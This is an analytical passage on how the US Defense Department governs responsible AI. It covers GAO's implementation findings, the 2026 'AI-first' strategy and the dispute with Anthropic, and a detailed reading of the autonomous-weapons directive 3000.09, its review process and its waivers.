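Seven of the ten officials GAO asked described plans for monitoring, which is more than one might have expected from DIU's 2022 review. Their answers don't show that the money or tools for those plans exist.

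Some respondents described practical obstacles. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the most dangerous military work presumably takes place. The Air Force reported that companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. This directly hinders the traceable principle, and better paperwork inside DoD will not solve the problem.

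In April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway was published, CDAO's own records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort across the department as incomplete, leaving 35, or slightly more than half. The count is crude because naming a lead and building a testing system each count as one line of effort.

The Responsible AI Working Council stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to get examples of good practice from other components while it was designing its own oversight. The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it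 meets, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

Staffing may be the harder problem. In 2023, DoD authorized ten Responsible AI positions at CDAO, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026, CDAO had filled three of them, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring. Even ten people would be few for at least 378 use cases, so the Pathway always depended on the components to do most of the work. But the components told GAO it would help them to have more access to experts on the guidelines, who were supposed to be at CDAO.

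GAO recommended that CDAO write a charter for the council and deal with its shortage of Responsible AI staff. DoD agreed to both in an email. On 22 October, only eight days after publishing the recommendations, GAO told NPR that DoD had not yet carried out either one.

DoD's agreement with GAO's past recommendations on AI has not always led it to carry them out. GAO (2022) recommended that the department define roles and responsibilities for collaboration on AI, and DoD agreed. In a later review, GAO recommended that DoD assign responsibility for identifying its AI workforce and set a timeline, and DoD partly agreed. According to Bot Mutiny, GAO reported that these recommendations were still open in May 2026 and suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry them out.

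Alissa Czyz, who directed the new review, explained to NPR why components could treat the tenets so differently. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," she said, adding that it was not a department instruction. In the memorandum, Hicks ordered specific offices to produce specific plans by set dates, but she did not give anyone the job of stopping a project that ignored the tenets.

### The strategy of January 2026

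On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed a new AI strategy to make DoD an "AI-first" fighting force. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) devotes one paragraph to "clarifying" Responsible AI, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

The paragraph requires the AI models DoD uses to have no "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers and to be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave CDAO 90 days to devise tests of a model's objectivity, which would become a main criterion for buying one. He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every DoD contract for AI services.

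This shifts the main obligations from DoD to its suppliers. For Hicks, Responsible AI meant duties that DoD took on for its own conduct, beyond obeying the law. In Hegseth's paragraph, it is mainly a set of conditions for suppliers, who may not restrict how DoD uses their products as long as the use is legal.

The strategy does not repeal or even mention the five principles, so they appear to remain DoD policy. In October 2026, GAO still defined Responsible AI as the approach that puts them into practice. The principles also have little direct conflict with the new paragraph. None of them concerns a supplier's terms of use, and DoD can test, audit and switch off a model whether or not its maker restricts it.

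The equitable principle may be an exception. Companies often reduce unintended bias by adjusting how a model responds. Hegseth did not define "ideological tuning", so a cautious company may remove adjustments that help meet the principle.

Hegseth also directed CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy. That guidance includes the Pathway and the toolkit, so CDAO has a mandate to rewrite them. How it uses that mandate will probably matter more than the strategy's omission of the principles.

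Other parts of the strategy could weaken the principles more than its paragraph on Responsible AI does. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for the testing that the reliable principle requires. He lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. As written, that power covers the tenets and the Pathway. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

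Defense One (2026) read the strategy as treating Responsible AI and ethical considerations as blockers. That goes somewhat further than the text, which names neither as a blocker. But an official could find plenty of support in the strategy for skipping a Responsible AI assessment and almost none for insisting on one.

Hegseth's argument for speed deserves some weight. If an adversary fields better AI first, soldiers may die because DoD was slow, and a review process that ignores this risk is not obviously the ethical choice. But the strategy chooses speed in advance for every system, even though delaying an office assistant carries very different risks from fielding a targeting tool that misidentifies people. It has no equivalent of the Board's proposal to sort systems by risk.

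### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for unrestricted models soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses, which it refused to do.

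Amodei argued that fully autonomous weapons cannot yet match the judgment of trained troops and need safeguards that do not exist today. He said Anthropic had offered to work with DoD to make such systems more reliable, and that, as far as the company knew, the two prohibitions had not held back the military's use of its models.

DoD's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. He called the department's demand a "common-sense request" that would keep Anthropic from endangering critical operations and troops (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If DoD wanted neither use, accepting the prohibitions would have restricted it little in the short term. Its more serious argument is that a military that depends on a product does not want the seller deciding which lawful missions the product can support.

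Officials threatened both to force Anthropic to hand over its technology and to blacklist the company. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that DoD needs Claude and the second that Claude is a danger. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later DoD's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

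A divided federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September 2026. The two judges in the majority found "ample support" for DoD's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear it, because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

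The case depends on procurement law, and a win for either side would not change the five principles. The case does affect how much they matter, because a supplier's prohibition limits how DoD uses a model even if DoD changes its own policy. Under "any lawful use" contracts, the only limits left are the law and whatever rules the department keeps for itself.

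## How does the autonomous weapons directive use the principles?

Directive 3000.09, DoD's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, is the most important of the department's own rules for weapons. DoD first issued it on 21 November 2012, before the AI Ethical Principles existed, and wrote the principles into it when it reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. Since then, senior officials have had to check some autonomous weapons against the principles before DoD develops them and again before it fields them. In June 2026 President Trump gave DoD 90 days to update the directive, and it is unclear whether the department has done so.

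### What DoD added in 2023

Ash Carter, who later launched DIU, issued the first version of the directive as deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A May 2017 amendment to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) only updated titles and references.

The policy section of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) cites the principles in two clauses. One requires that the use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "will be consistent with the DoD AI Ethical Principles". The other applies this requirement to the "design, development, deployment, and use" of the AI, also requires consistency with the Pathway, and reprints the five principles as DoD adopted them in 2020.

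So the Pathway has more force for weapons than for other AI. But CDAO has orders to align existing AI guidance with the January 2026 strategy. If it rewrites the Pathway, the standard for weapons would presumably change even if no one edits the directive.

Other parts of the directive cover some of the same ground as the principles in more specific terms.

| Principle | Closest specific requirement in the 2023 directive |
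|---|---|
| Responsible | People who authorize, direct or operate the weapon use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war; the services certify operators' training |
| Equitable | Nothing on bias; the nearest is a check, in the first senior review, that the design accounts for "risks to non-targets" |
| Traceable | Technologies and data sources are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" |
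| Reliable | Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and further tests after changes to the system |
| Governable | Operators have clear procedures for deactivating functions; a weapon that cannot keep to its limits of time and area ends the attack or asks an operator |

The governable row partly answers a question that DoD left open in 2020, when it cut the wording that specified who or what must be able to shut a system down. Operators need a way to shut it down. But an order to stop cannot reach a drone that has lost radio contact, so the automatic cut-off may matter more in practice.

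The directive gives the least guidance on the equitable principle. Suppose target-recognition software often mistakes one kind of civilian truck for a rocket launcher. That is a dangerous unintended bias, but the directive doesn't specifically require programs to compare error rates across kinds of vehicles. A program would have to derive that requirement from the principle itself or from its general duty to minimize failures.

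On human judgment, the principles added little, because the Board had taken its wording from the 2012 directive in the first place.

DIU and its guidelines do not appear in the directive's policy, responsibilities, review criteria or definitions. DIU's worksheets can enter the process only through CDAO's voluntary toolkit. The directive can still apply to DIU's projects, because "fielding" covers any operational use of a weapon, even a prototype. A company with a fast DIU contract therefore cannot avoid senior review by calling its weapon a prototype.

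Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and worked on the revision, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Although the document grew from 15 pages to 24, experts told Breaking Defense that it mostly added clarity and imposed no major new limits. That seems right about which weapons DoD may build, but the 2023 version gave reviewers a new ground for rejecting a weapon, since its AI now has to meet the principles.

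### What makes a weapon autonomous

Under DoD's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The technology is not especially new. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that could find and destroy enemy radars by itself.

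Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", which means that they choose their own targets but a person can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may perform many other functions by itself, such as tracking targets, ranking them and deciding when to fire. For example, a missile that homes in on a chosen aircraft after launch is semi-autonomous.

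These definitions depend on what the operator does, so even a very advanced weapon can be semi-autonomous. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can find and track targets and coordinate in swarms. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision to attack. So the military reportedly uses the drones as semi-autonomous weapons, though they might be capable of more autonomy.

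This raises the worry that someone could change a weapon's classification in the field with a software setting. To address this, the directive treats a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous for approval purposes. It also bars commanders from using or modifying a weapon in a way that would need senior review unless the weapon has that approval.

### A drone swarm and a formation of tanks

The hardest term to apply is "specific target group". The directive's examples include "a particular formation of enemy tanks". A general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank, doesn't qualify.

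Just Security tests the definition with an imagined attack. Aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm at it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover.

If the formation had stayed together, the case would be fairly easy. An operator selected that group, and the drones would only have had to divide the tanks among themselves, so the swarm would be semi-autonomous and would not need senior review.

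If the drones can recognize the same tanks after the group scatters, one could argue that they are still attacking the group the operator chose. If they instead search the area for anything that looks like that model of tank, they are attacking a type of target, which the directive excludes from the definition. They might then hit a tank from another unit that the commander didn't know about, or one whose crew is trying to surrender.

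The directive does not specify how long a group of targets remains selected, or whether it still counts as the selected group after it disperses. It requires a weapon to finish its attack within limits of time and place that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request instructions. On a cautious reading, the swarm should break off. But the commander could have intended from the start to destroy those tanks anywhere within five kilometers, in which case the limits would permit the search.

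The designers' intentions also matter, because the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to attack only selected targets. Under that definition, a swarm that strays by accident does not become an autonomous weapon. But if its makers built in a mode for hunting scattered tanks by type, that mode is autonomous and the swarm should go through senior review.

According to Just Security, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the search led to an unlawful attack. The responsible principle keeps DoD personnel answerable for the "use" of AI, but DoD had dropped the Board's word "outcomes", which would have helped here. The reliable principle is more useful because it calls for "explicit, well-defined uses", and a use is not very well defined if it doesn't cover what happens when tanks move.

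### Targeting software outside the directive

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion has become the most important, because much of the AI used in recent wars helps people find targets but does not fire anything itself.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran. Such use came under scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because of outdated data. Software that only recommends a target is probably outside Directive 3000.09, even if an officer approves its recommendations in seconds. The five principles still apply to such software, but it does not go through the senior review that enforces them.

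CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that DoD should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would close a gap, since bad data can lead to the wrong people being killed whether a drone or a person acts on it. It could also send much ordinary analysis software to three very busy Pentagon officials for review, so DoD would need a way to identify the systems that actually shape decisions to attack.

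### Is a human always "in the loop"?

A Defense Department official told NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

The directive does not require a human "in the loop" in the usual sense of the phrase. The Congressional Research Service uses "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, where a person selects the targets. It describes fully autonomous weapons as "out of the loop" and says that, contrary to many news reports, US policy does not prohibit developing or using them. The directive sets out how to get them approved, which would be unnecessary if a person always had to choose the target.

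The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service reads this as requiring human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. For example, a commander might send a radar-hunting drone into an area for one hour after checking that only enemy radars are operating there. On this reading, the commander may have exercised enough judgment even though the drone chooses which radar to attack.

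The official could have meant "in the loop" in this looser sense, or could have been describing current practice. Just Security found no reports that the US military has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though DoD has not said outright that it hasn't. But the official presented the practice as a rule, which would be harder to abandon.

### The two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon that needs senior review must get approval twice, each time from three officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development, which begins once a preliminary design is complete. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering.

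The first review mostly covers design and plans. Officials verify that the weapon allows for human judgment, stays within limits on time and area, accounts for risks to non-targets and minimizes failures. They also check for adequate test plans and a preliminary legal review. If the weapon uses AI, they verify that "plans are in place to ensure consistency" with the principles and the Pathway.

By the second review, the program must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could make the weapon fail. The legal review must be complete, and the three officials must verify that the deployment and use of the AI "will be consistent" with the principles.

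At the first review of the tank-hunting swarm, officials could ask how long the drones may search and what they do when they lose contact. At the second, they could ask how often the drones had attacked decoys or tractors in tests. The record would not need to be perfect, because the directive defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and leaves the acceptable level to the reviewers.

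The directive also sets no test for whether a weapon is "consistent" with the principles. Instead, it tells the under secretary for research and engineering and CDAO to work out "concrete, testable requirements". CDAO's shortage of Responsible AI staff probably makes that harder. Without good requirements, reviewers would have to judge a weapon against the principles themselves, which are five rather general sentences.

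DoD also created an Autonomous Weapon System Working Group in 2023 to support the reviewers. Its members come from the three under secretaries' offices, the Joint Staff, CDAO, the general counsel and the office for operational testing. It can advise a military service on whether a weapon needs review and on likely problems, but it doesn't approve anything.

### Exemptions, waivers and secrecy

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

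- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles and ships from sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that target equipment, so a gun that automatically fired at people approaching a base would need review. Exempting missile defenses makes sense because missiles can arrive too fast for a person to select each one.

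Exempt weapons skip only the senior review. The principles, the testing rules and the legal review still apply to them. A program must also document why its weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. However, the directive does not require the working group to confirm the exemption. In a case like the tank swarm, a program office has an incentive to choose the reading that lets it skip two reviews.

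The deputy secretary may waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, has criticized the directive for its loopholes, and the waiver looks like the largest. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers. Under a waiver, the duty to follow the principles would remain, but the three senior officials would no longer have to verify compliance.

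Congress partly addressed this in the defense authorization act for 2026, which requires DoD to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive, according to the Congressional Research Service. That requirement may not cover waivers by Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board. The directive is not a statute, so the board could apparently waive the directive's requirements, and such a waiver would arguably not be issued under the directive.

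The public cannot tell whether any weapon has passed senior review. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. An earlier act requires DoD to send the defense committees a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of these weapons, so some members of Congress should know more.

GAO's 2025 survey offers a little evidence on weapons projects more generally, since the projects it covered included weapons for target recognition and for detecting camouflaged objects, as NPR noted. Its uneven results suggest that putting the principles into a binding document has not made every program follow them closely. The survey does not show that any of the weapons projects broke the directive, which may not have required senior review for them.

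### Trump's order to update the directive

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It gave DoD 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review of the directive every year. The update must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the memorandum's wider policy of adopting AI faster. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, described the memorandum as a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails.

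The memorandum has counterparts for most of the AI Ethical Principles, though it does not mention them. Commanders "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting legal and civil liberties obligations. AI must be reliable and "controllable", meaning someone can monitor it and take corrective action, much as the governable principle requires. The memorandum also restores a requirement that DoD had cut from the Board's reliable principle, that AI be robust even outside its intended conditions.

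The memorandum covers the other two principles less fully. It forbids the use of AI to "embed ideological bias", which is much narrower than minimizing unintended bias. It has no clear equivalent of the traceable principle's requirement that personnel understand a system and be able to audit its data and methods. It also doesn't require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. DoD could keep all of these requirements in an updated directive, since the memorandum doesn't rule them out, but the president has not told it to.

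An annual review makes sense for technology that changes this quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a new policy could be outdated within six months. But weapons take years to build, so a program might pass its first review under one version of the directive and face its second under another.

In mid-August 2026, three weeks before the deadline, *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of directives, still dated the directive 25 January 2023. There seem to be no news reports of a new version since then, so as far as is publicly known, the 2023 text and its references to the principles remain in force. If DoD changes the directive, it must explain the change to the defense committees within 30 days. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so part of the new policy on military AI may never become public.

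### Proposals in Congress

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what DoD was considering for the update. He told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz was less worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons and thinks the 2023 version can adapt to new technology. But he saw an opportunity for Congress to write into law "the centrality of the human" in decisions about force.

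The Senate's defense authorization bill of 2026 would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also ban using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would require DoD to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share its safety testing with Congress. The bill had not reached the floor when NOTUS described it in June.

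A statute would be much harder to waive than a directive, and the bill's ban on planning attacks could cover targeting software that Directive 3000.09 does not. But like the directive, the bill does not define "appropriate", so DoD could argue that a commander who launches a swarm and lets it choose which tanks to attack has already exercised the judgment the law requires.
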